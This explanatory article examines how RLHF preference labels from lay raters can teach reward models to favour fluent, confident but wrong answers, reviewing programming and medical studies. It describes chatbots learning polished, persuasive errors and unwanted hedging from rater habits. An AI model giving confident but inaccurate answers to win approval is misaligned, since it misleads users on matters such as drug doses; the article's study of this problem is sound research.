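# Non-expert preference for fluent but wrong AI answers, and what it predicts about reward models

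## How human ratings become a reward model, and why the rater's knowledge matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and companies still use it.

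Many of the people who compare answers are lay raters, with no professional knowledge of the subject. In several studies, lay raters judged fluent, confident answers to be as good as correct ones, or better, while specialists marked the same answers wrong or unsafe. Whether that gap harms a reward model depends on what the lay raters got wrong and on what we take a rating to be.

### From two answers to a chatbot

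In an invented example, an adult took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets for a headache two hours ago, still has the headache, and asks a chatbot whether to take two more. The chatbot produces two answers, one polished and one plain. The polished answer is three paragraphs long. It opens sympathetically, correctly explains how quickly the drug reaches its peak in the blood, and says a second dose now is fine as long as the day's total stays under the limit. The plain answer is: "No. Leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." The plain answer is correct. Most of the sentences in the polished answer are true, but it gets the timing of the second dose wrong, which is what the user needed to know.

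A raw language model only continues a text, so the developer has to train it to answer questions before anyone can compare its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later systems. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then compared answers that the model had written.

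Comparing answers is a simple task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. The conversation continued from the reply they chose. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for each question. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases.

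Suppose the rater picks the polished answer about paracetamol. Her choice becomes a preference label, which records the question, the two answers and which one she judged better. The label does not include her reason, identify the four-hour rule as the point at issue, or show that the chosen answer is correct. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) stresses that the "chosen" answer in such data is only better than the alternatives it was compared with, and that every answer may be wrong.

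The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, which developers alter to output a single score instead of the next word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model on many pairs of answers until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The difference between two scores represents how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the other. One label about paracetamol changes the model very little, but over tens of thousands of pairs it learns whatever features of a text go together with being chosen. It can then score answers that no person has read.

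Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So the models had mostly learned preferences shared across the rater pool (the group from which a developer draws its raters), not the quirks of individual raters. But all five groups came from the same small team, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict a physician's choices.

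Bai and colleagues found that the scores of their helpfulness model were well calibrated: when the scores implied that seven in ten raters would prefer one reply, about seven in ten did. This is useful to engineers, but a reward model that faithfully reproduces its raters' choices will also reproduce their mistakes.

In the last step, the chatbot answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 questions without human labels for this step and added a penalty to stop the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. A developer can also use the reward model as a filter by having the chatbot write, say, sixteen answers and sending the user the one with the highest score. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot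 directly on the preference labels, a method called Direct Preference Optimization, but the labels still determine which kinds of answers become more likely.

If raters have preferred the polished style of answer often enough, the next person who asks about a second dose will get a similar answer. The chatbot can favour that style more strongly than the raters did, because training pushes it toward whatever scores well. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns in noisy labels, and the chatbot's training then amplifies the errors.

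Chatbot training has expanded beyond the 2022 recipe, and by September 2026 Lambert counts RLHF as one stage among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the chatbot for being right. AI models also now supply many of the preference labels that people once supplied. Yet Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Advice about headache tablets is harder to check automatically than a sum, so in a case like this one the judge's knowledge still matters a lot.

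### What the early raters could be expected to notice

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links, which the researchers call probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. The team had picked its main workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by label quality. When the team later compared about 320 labels, its own researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

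OpenAI told its contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. This works only if raters can tell when they lack the expertise, and a question about headache tablets does not look like a specialist one. The reward model learned from labels for which contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about.

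The same work contains a hint that raters' habits pass to the models trained on their ratings. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, such as what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that their instruction to reward modesty about what one knows had led contractors to favour hedging, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Hedging is an example of style, meaning here any property of an answer that can change while its correctness stays the same, such as length, layout or a confident tone.

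### Missed errors, equal ratings and reversals

Discussions of lay raters often run together findings that have quite different consequences for a reward model.

A rater who judges a polished medical answer correct despite its mistake might still reject it when she sees it beside a plain, correct one. The contradiction between them gives her a clue that a single answer doesn't, and she may stop and think. Or she may remain unsure and pick the correct answer because she prefers short ones. Missing the error in a single answer shows only that her choice between the two will carry no reliable information about the mistake.

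On average, lay raters give right and wrong answers the same marks, or split about evenly when they have to choose. Half the labels then raise the polished answer's score and half lower it, so the reward model ends up scoring the two answers about the same. Anthropic's practice of dropping the weakest preferences would remove many such pairs from the data. Either way, these ratings don't push the chatbot towards the correct dose or the wrong one.

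Equal average ratings for right and wrong answers can hide a bias toward polish, though. If polish is equally common in both groups and raters judge nothing else, the two groups will get the same average rating, even though raters choose the more polished answer in every pair where polish differs. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to value polish and nothing about correctness.

A reversal occurs when lay raters prefer one answer of a pair and experts prefer the other. The labels record only which answer each rater chose, so a reward model can learn from lay labels to rank a polished but wrong answer above a plain, correct one only if most raters chose the wrong one. If four lay raters in ten choose the polished answer, the plain one still scores higher, though by a smaller margin than it should. If six in ten do, the polished answer scores higher. A study showing that many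 people missed a mistake therefore doesn't establish a reversal unless it also shows which answer they chose when the correct one was available.

The consistency of the mistake matters as much as its frequency. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier machine-learning research for the point that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but that errors in a consistent direction persist through training and are not fixed by more data. The preprint is about biases caused by raters' condition while they work, not by ignorance, and its claim about reward models is an inference, not an experimental result. Still, the same reasoning applies to lay raters. If they pick the wrong dose by accident, their errors will tend to cancel out, unlike errors that come from a shared trust in a confident tone.

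*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common sources of error in preference data, and includes fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies. In an early example from Bai and colleagues, reward models strongly preferred a well-written account of the US presidential election that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) over an honest admission of not knowing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the honest reply offered only a suggestion to try Google, so a person might prefer the flawed account even after noticing the error. The researchers had also written the example themselves, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may explain the models' preference.

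### Who counts as an expert

A reversal exists only relative to an expert verdict, so the definition of "expert" matters. Here, an expert rater is someone with professional training in the subject of the answer, so a physician is a lay rater on a question about tenancy law.

Experts disagree with one another. Physicians largely agree on the minimum gap between paracetamol doses, but they may split on whether a patient with recurring headaches needs a scan. When they do, a lay rater who disagrees with one physician may not be showing ignorance. Some disagreement remains even when no rater lacks knowledge. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, roughly the same as the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues report for their contractors on a much broader range of tasks.

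Experts can also be biased in ways that lay raters are not. A physician who knows that an AI wrote an answer may judge it more harshly or be more easily impressed. Blind rating, in which raters do not know whether a person or an AI wrote the answer, removes this bias, and expert ratings made without it deserve less trust.

Experts also value some things that users do not. A physician may mark the plain answer down for leaving out a warning about liver disease, while the person with the headache is glad it is only two lines long. They disagree even though neither is wrong about paracetamol. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so raters who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. Before treating the expert's choice as the correct label, one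 has to know whether it was based on a fact about the drug or on a professional preference for a certain kind of answer.

### What a rating is for

Lambert illustrates the difference between matters of taste and matters of fact with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from ChatGPT. There is no correct answer to which poem is better, so people's preferences are the only thing one could measure. The question of who is president of the United States, however, has a right answer whatever anyone prefers. RLHF was developed for problems like comparing the poems, where nobody can write down a rule for what is good, but developers have collected preferences in the same way for both kinds of question.

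A rating can therefore be treated either as a report of what the rater likes or as evidence about what is true. If it is a report of what she likes, the rater who chose the polished paracetamol answer made no mistake, and a reward model that scores that answer higher describes her preference correctly. The physician who chose the plain answer has different preferences, much as two readers might prefer different poems. The disagreement counts as an error only if the ratings are treated as evidence about the dosage, because then there is a fact for a rating to get wrong, and the first rater's is wrong.

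She very likely preferred the polished answer because she took it to be correct, and would drop it if she knew about the four-hour rule. Replacing her actual preference with the one she would have if she knew the facts makes the facts the standard again. This is an argument for the second reading, and for medical questions a convincing one.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, refines this distinction by describing three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public. Each role calls for different people. Coyne thinks style is largely a matter for the designers, while deciding what counts as offensive requires evidence of community standards. For factual matters, such as whether a chatbot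 has a medication dose right, he would select raters for their expertise. A majority vote of lay raters can't replace that expertise. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic result on majority voting, adding voters improves the verdict if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and lay raters in a reversal don't meet that condition.

Ratings may not reflect stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues collect decades of research in which people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In their analysis of two datasets of human ratings, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These were contested questions of value, and they grant that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A lay rater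 comparing two answers about drug doses falls between these cases, because one answer is clearly better but she cannot tell which. Her choice may then be only a reaction to the headings and the tone, and so neither good evidence about the drug nor a settled preference.

In practice, the instructions have mixed the readings. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful *and* honest reply in a single choice, and OpenAI's contractors had to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that a rater with such instructions cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own sense of these words or her community's. He would have different people judge different qualities. For the headache question, a physician or pharmacist would check the interval between doses, and ordinary users would judge which answer is easier to follow. Coyne leaves open how much each judgment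 should count towards the reward.

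## Programmers choosing between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers

Programming is a good place to look for reversals because someone can usually run the code to see whether an answer is wrong, and programmers have already written many answers to compare with a chatbot's. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, the person who asked a question can mark one reply as accepted.

*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023; presented at the CHI conference in 2024) compared accepted Stack Overflow answers with ChatGPT's. Participants preferred the human answer about two times in three, but people often cite the study as proof that programmers prefer ChatGPT even though half its answers are wrong. Participants did prefer wrong ChatGPT answers in some comparisons, but it takes some arithmetic to work out how many.

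### Half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors

Researchers at Purdue University sampled 517 Stack Overflow questions, split almost evenly between conceptual questions, how-to questions and requests for help with debugging. The questions ranged from popular to barely read, and about half were posted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer. They labelled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answer, official documentation and tutorials. An answer could differ from the accepted one and still count as correct.

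By this standard, 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. (The preprint counts 248 correct answers and 259 incorrect ones, which add up to only 507. The second number should probably be 269.) Of the incorrect answers, 54% were based on a misreading of the question or the concept behind it, 36% stated something false, such as that a library function solves a problem when it doesn't, and 28% included faulty code. Misused terms appeared in 12%, including errors as minor as calling Python code "perl" in a heading. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once. Nearly half were logic errors, and code with these can run without an error message and give the wrong result.

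The researchers also judged 77% of the answers wordier than necessary. Using language-analysis software on a separate sample of 2,000 pairs, they found that ChatGPT used more words associated with confidence and analytical thinking than people did, and much less informal language. Its answers included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it".

The labellers knew that ChatGPT had written the answers they were marking. Two of them agreed closely on a trial batch and then divided up the rest, so most answers had only one judge. Still, one can look up what a function does, so the label "incorrect" depends less on the labeller's attitude to AI than a helpfulness rating would.

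### What the twelve participants saw and chose

For the user study, the researchers recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. Eight described themselves as proficient programmers, three as competent and one as a beginner. The researchers randomly chose eight questions from the labelled set, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. Three questions were about JavaScript, two about HTML and CSS, and one each about C++, PHP and Python.

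Participants read the question, then saw the two answers one at a time, rating each out of five for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness. They then chose the answer they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, and said which answer, if either, was incorrect. The answers appeared in random order with the same formatting. Participants could search the web and read documentation, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes in total and completed about five questions each, producing 56 rated pairs.

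The programmers rated the human answers more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 against 3.21 on average), more useful (4.21 against 3.42) and more concise (4.16 against 3.69). They rated the two about equally comprehensive. They preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82%.

The researchers hid the source of each answer, but participants guessed it correctly about 81% of the time from the answer's formal language, length, tidy structure and sometimes its strange errors. The ratings therefore weren't really blind, and some participants may have marked ChatGPT down because they recognised it.

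### How often a wrong answer beat the accepted one

The most quoted figure is that 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were wrong. Most of that comes from the choice of questions rather than from participants being drawn to errors. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants rated every question equally often and ignored correctness, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would be wrong. The figure of 77.27% corresponds to 17 wrong answers out of 22, compared with about 14 if participants ignored correctness. With so few choices, a difference of three could easily be chance.

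The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. A preference rate of 34.82% in 56 pairs is 19.5 choices, not 22, and 77.27% of 19.5 is about 15 wrong answers, not 17. With either count, participants preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer to the accepted human answer in roughly 27% to 30% of all comparisons.

For a reward model, the more useful number is how often participants preferred ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong, since only those pairs offered a choice between a wrong answer and an accepted one. Estimating it requires an assumption about what share of the ratings went to those pairs. Participants could skip questions, saw them all in the same order and mostly ran out of time before the end, so the questions near the top of the survey probably received more ratings. The table gives the result for three possible shares.

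| Share of the 56 pairs with a wrong ChatGPT answer | If participants chose 15 wrong answers | If they chose 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Half (28 pairs) | 54% | 61% |
| Five in eight (35 pairs) | 43% | 49% |
| Three quarters (42 pairs) | 36% | 40% |

The middle row uses the mix of questions the researchers chose and is the best guess. In that row, programmers chose the accepted answer slightly more often than the wrong one, so a reward model trained on these choices would probably score the accepted answer only slightly higher. But if the early questions happened to be ones ChatGPT got right, programmers chose the wrong answer in most comparisons between a wrong answer and an accepted one. The average could also hide a single question on which nearly everyone picked the wrong answer.

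Oddly, on the same mix as in the middle row, participants chose ChatGPT in only about 5 of the 21 pairs where it was right. They may have preferred the human answers to those three questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, but three questions are too few to say more.

### Why participants missed the errors

When asked to identify the incorrect answer, participants failed 39.34% of the time. The preprint's abstract instead gives 39.34% as the share of choices that went to ChatGPT, which may explain some of the confusion in retellings. The denominator of this figure is also unclear, since 39.34% matches 24 out of 61 but no count out of 56 pairs, so it is safest to read it as roughly 40%.

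Participants did not always prefer an answer whose errors they had missed, but their reasons for missing errors and for preferring answers overlapped. In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions led them to believe a wrong answer. Two said that it sounded human. When asked about their general preferences, ten named correctness as the main factor. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two preferred the casual tone of Stack Overflow.

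The researchers noticed that participants generally caught a mistake only when it was obvious. When checking it meant running the code in a separate program or reading documentation, they often missed it or underestimated how serious it was. Two of the twelve marked an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it. Participants seem to have wanted a correct answer and used the quality of the explanation to guess which one it was, rather than preferring confident prose over truth.

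Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between participants' self-rated knowledge of each topic and their success at finding the error. Expertise may still help. With a few dozen judgements from twelve people, only a very strong effect would have reached significance, and self-ratings are a rough measure of knowledge.

### What twelve people can establish

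Kabir and colleagues argue that 56 ratings partly make up for having only 12 participants. The extra ratings help, but one person's five ratings reflect the same habits, and everyone judged answers to the same few questions. Even if the judgements were independent, 17 wrong choices in 35 pairs would be compatible with a true rate between about one third and two thirds. The study is good evidence that people who can program sometimes choose a wrong answer over a correct one shown beside it, but it doesn't show whether most of them would.

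These participants also may not count as lay raters. Only one was a professional, but nearly all could read the code, so they were much better informed than a typical crowdworker would be. Their expertise could vary by question, though, since a competent Python programmer may know little PHP and be close to a lay rater on PHP questions. The business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) are truly lay raters, because they can't program and have to judge an AI's code from a plain-language explanation.

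The participants may have differed from the researchers who labelled the answers as much in time spent as in knowledge. The participants spent about four minutes on each pair, while the researchers spent about 216 hours labelling 517 answers, or roughly 25 minutes per answer, including time spent agreeing on the categories. Some of the apparent gap between novices and experts may therefore come from how carefully they read. The contractors and crowdworkers who produce preference labels often read at closer to the participants' pace.

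### A similar study with the opposite preference

A different Kabir, at Virginia Tech, ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, asked 30 Java developers to each compare ten pairs of answers without knowing the source. The developers preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68%. A majority favoured ChatGPT's answer on 25 of the 32 questions and Stack Overflow's on five, with two ties.

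The programmers' preferences correlated much more strongly with readability (0.70) and informativeness (0.73) than with their own judgement of whether ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26). The researchers suggest that both answers were usually correct, so the programmers couldn't choose between them on that basis. They had compared answers to all 130 questions in their collection and found none fundamentally wrong. Without this explanation, the correlations would suggest that such ratings teach a reward model to value polish and ignore the truth.

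That check was looser than the one at Purdue. The Virginia Tech researchers compared answers on relevance, readability, comprehensiveness, informativeness and how easily the code could be reused, but not separately on correctness, so they may have missed the smaller kinds of error that the Purdue team recorded. But they used questions that Java projects on GitHub had cited, so these probably had well-known answers, and the Purdue team found that ChatGPT did better on popular questions (55% correct, against 42% for the least popular). The 68% therefore probably reflects a preference between two mostly adequate answers. One of the Stack Overflow answers pasted in 386 lines of someone else's code without explaining its logic, and ChatGPT's two short examples were easier to use.

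The developers were also more often unsure whether a Stack Overflow answer was correct (69 ratings) than whether a ChatGPT answer was (40). If unsure raters favour the answer they can understand, they will give clear explanations credit for correctness even when the answers are wrong. Favouring the more understandable answer is usually sensible, which may be why it is hard to stop doing so when it fails.

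### Programmers judging AI code since then

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The Purdue team also tested GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Because the sample included only questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, this result is weak evidence of GPT-4's overall error rate.

The closest current figure comes from a different kind of work. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports on a codebase that Anthropic's Claude wrote entirely, and finds at least one inaccuracy in roughly one in four or five of Claude's responses to the user. Claude was right about 94% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79% of the time when it proposed a fix to a design. These figures aren't comparable with the 52%, because the questions, the user and the standard of correctness all differ.

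Nobody seems to have repeated the choice experiment with a coding model from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) has a similar design. It tested code from three models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, for correctness and asked developers to rate the code. But the developers saw only one solution from each model, so their ratings can't show whether they preferred a model or just that piece of code. The best Python solution passed only five of seven tests.

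A larger experiment measures missed errors more precisely, although its material came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged AI-written assertions for short functions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output has the properties it should. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 to accept one. Experience, skill in Python and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who did better.

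Plain-language comments beside the assertions didn't help overall. Comments that described only part of what an assertion did made participants less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than no comment did. This fits what the Purdue participants said about explanations, and here the researchers could check it against a known answer.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so a reward model trained on their judgements would tend to favour correct assertions overall, even though their 49% accuracy on the incorrect ones was no better than chance. On some items, the judgements would not help. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it mishandled a number that appeared twice in the first list, and would have rejected a correct result. Only 10% of participants caught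 this, while 92% accepted the correct assertion, so they accepted the two at almost the same rate. On another function, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Collecting more ratings would not correct mistakes like these, because most participants made them.

Each participant saw one assertion at a time, so the experiment can't show which they would have preferred side by side. Comparisons between whole models are more encouraging. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which covers 31 models, a measure that combines whether the code works with how well it follows the user's instructions predicts human preference substantially better than either does alone. So people's preferences track correctness to some degree when averaged over many answers, even if raters miss particular errors. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested how well programmers judged code from a model before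 and after RLHF.

Programmers can also check code by testing it, which doesn't require careful reading. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), ten participants admitted to checking AI-written code only superficially, and one described the method as "tests pass, zap, done". This can work if the tests are good. In the codebase that Claude wrote, about 14% of the steps that the researchers checked introduced an error, and tests that Claude had also written caught the errors before they entered the project's permanent record. But tests can't check explanations of concepts, which about a third of the Purdue questions asked for.

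## Lay and professional ratings of medical and legal advice

Researchers who study medical and legal advice need professionals to say which answers are good, because users can't check the advice as easily as a programmer can run code. A patient can't safely test a drug dose, and a tenant may find out that legal advice was wrong only after acting on it. The results therefore depend on how the professionals judged the answers.

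In the medical studies, lay raters often missed problems that physicians noticed. There is much weaker evidence that they preferred worse answers to better ones. Specialists sometimes liked the chatbot's answers as much as patients did, and on questions about cancer treatment, patients trusted the chatbot much less than the oncologists' ratings would suggest.

### GPT-3 and the doctors on HealthTap

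*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in NEJM AI, tested whether lay people trust inaccurate medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions, covering six areas from prevention to surgery and recovery, from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. They put each question to a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT and asked four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco to grade its answers.

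Each physician marked an answer "yes" if everything in it was accurate, "maybe" if some of it was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and "no" if any of it was inaccurate. An answer counted as high accuracy if it received no "no" marks and at most two "maybe" marks. Of GPT-3's answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

The researchers then made three sets of 30 question-and-answer pairs: one with the HealthTap doctors' answers, one with high-accuracy AI answers and one with low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited three groups of about 100 people online, and each person read ten pairs chosen at random.

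The first group had to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Ratings by people like these are therefore, in practice, blind to the source, unlike those in the Purdue programming study, where participants usually recognised ChatGPT's answers.

The second group rated the answers without any information about the source.

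| What participants judged | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share calling the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers reliably higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers also averaged higher than the doctors', but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28 for validity and 0.16 for trust). Summaries of the study tend to overstate this result by saying that people preferred inaccurate AI advice to a doctor's.

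Participants also rated the accurate AI answers higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure in the table. Those differences weren't statistically significant either (p = 0.12 for validity and 0.16 for trust), and each answer had only about 8 to 12 ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score accurate AI answers only slightly higher than inaccurate ones, if at all.

The ratings of the doctors' answers are more worrying, because physicians rated those answers well and lay raters put them last. One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote one sentence saying the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. In another pair, the doctor's advice on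 taping an American football player's fingers was sensible but full of typos, while GPT-3's was tidy.

The three sets of answers were similar in average length (40 to 47 words), emotional tone and a standard readability score, so length doesn't explain why participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. However, these measures don't detect spelling mistakes or abrupt phrasing, either of which could have lowered the doctors' ratings.

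Participants rated one answer at a time, so the experiment can't establish a reversal. The abstract also warns that participants were inclined to follow "potentially harmful medical advice", but the physicians graded accuracy, completeness and how definite the advice was, not harm. Participants only imagined being the patient, and their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three sets.

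### What the accuracy grades measured

The low-accuracy group in this study included more than wrong answers. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth marked "yes" went into this group even though nobody had found an error in it, so a lay rater who called it valid had not clearly made a mistake.

The physicians also knew that they were grading AI answers, so Shekar and colleagues tested whether this mattered. Three of the original four physicians also graded the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians graded a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. Each answer's score was the sum of three physicians' grades, with a maximum of 9.

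| Average accuracy score out of 9 | AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians knew the source | 7.00 | 8.12 |
| Physicians did not know the source | 8.11 | 8.24 |

When physicians knew the source, they rated the AI's answers well below the doctors'. When they rated blind, the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). Ratings of completeness followed the same pattern. Different physicians did the two rounds, but both panels gave the doctors' answers almost the same scores, so a more generous second panel is unlikely to explain the change. Knowing the source seems to have lowered the scores for the AI's answers in particular.

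The paper calls this a bias against AI, and that is probably the main explanation. But a physician who expects mistakes may also check more carefully and find real ones that a colleague reading quickly would miss.

The retest casts doubt on the 44% figure. When three physicians grade an answer, it counts as low accuracy if it scores 6 or below. Given the published average and spread of the blind scores, at most 20 of the 150 AI answers (13%) could have scored that low. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the cut-off for three graders is slightly easier to pass than the one for four. Still, physicians who did not know the source would probably have accepted many of the "low accuracy" answers shown to lay raters, so it is less alarming that 87% of lay ratings called those answers valid.

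The third group of lay participants read the same kinds of answers with a randomly chosen label attributing them all to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect on most ratings but did affect trust. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trust with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. Low-accuracy answers scored 4.09 and 3.93, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate answers was therefore larger when participants thought a doctor had written them, but with only about 33 people per label, this could also be due to chance.

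Source labels matter a great deal when people compare a chatbot with a doctor, but less when crowdworkers label preferences. Crowdworkers usually know they are comparing two AI answers, so a general distrust of AI counts equally against both.

### When specialists preferred the chatbot too

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), specialists who read the same answers as patients mostly agreed with them, which suggests that polished text had not simply fooled the patients. The researchers took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, 20 from each of five fields, including paediatrics and general surgery. In August 2023 they put the questions to GPT-4, told it to write as a physician, and deleted phrases that would reveal the source.

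Sixty-four patients rated how empathetic each answer was and whether it would have helped them. Fifteen specialists, three for each field, rated the answers in their own field on the same questions, and also on correctness and potential harm. On a five-point scale, the patients gave ChatGPT 4.04 for helpfulness and the website's doctors 2.98. The specialists also rated ChatGPT higher on every measure, including correctness (4.51 against 3.55), and judged less of its advice potentially harmful. A reward model trained on either group's ratings would have learned to score ChatGPT's answers above the doctors'.

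Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, usually because the advice would lead to too much or too little treatment or testing. Specialists rated the flagged answers lower than the rest for correctness (3.84 against 4.62) and usefulness, but patients rated them just as highly as the others. The problems could be hard to see. For example, one judgement depended on knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

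This result, which Armbruster and colleagues call alarming, needs some qualification. Of the 16 answers flagged as dangerous, 15 were flagged by only one of the three specialists. The same specialists also rated correctness, so the flagged answers were bound to get lower marks for it. Patients were asked only whether an answer was friendly and would have helped, not whether it was correct or safe.

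Even the flagged ChatGPT answers scored 3.84 for correctness, above the 3.55 average for the website's doctors, so a patient who preferred a flagged answer to the doctor's may often have been choosing the better one. But the patients' ratings would not help anyone choose between a flagged ChatGPT answer and a sound one, which is the comparison developers need when they collect preference labels on a chatbot's own answers.

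A better-known study, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), also measured expert preferences, although it is sometimes cited as evidence about the public. It used 195 questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of ten studies by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), reports that the raters were licensed clinicians, who chose ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time without knowing the source. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, by Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), instead attributes this preference to the forum's users.

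### When physicians rejected the chatbot

The questions in those two studies came from the public. Physicians were much less impressed by AI answers when the questions came from other physicians. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli et al., 2025) compared answers GPT-3.5 gave in 2023 with those of a hospital's drug information service in Hannover. Clinicians had sent the service the 70 questions, most of them about a particular patient's medicines.

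The researchers call the three raters "beginner", "advanced" and "expert". The beginner was a hospital doctor with one year of experience, the advanced rater had four years, and the expert was a clinical pharmacologist with 23, so these labels do not distinguish lay people from specialists. The three raters preferred the service's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 comparisons, respectively.

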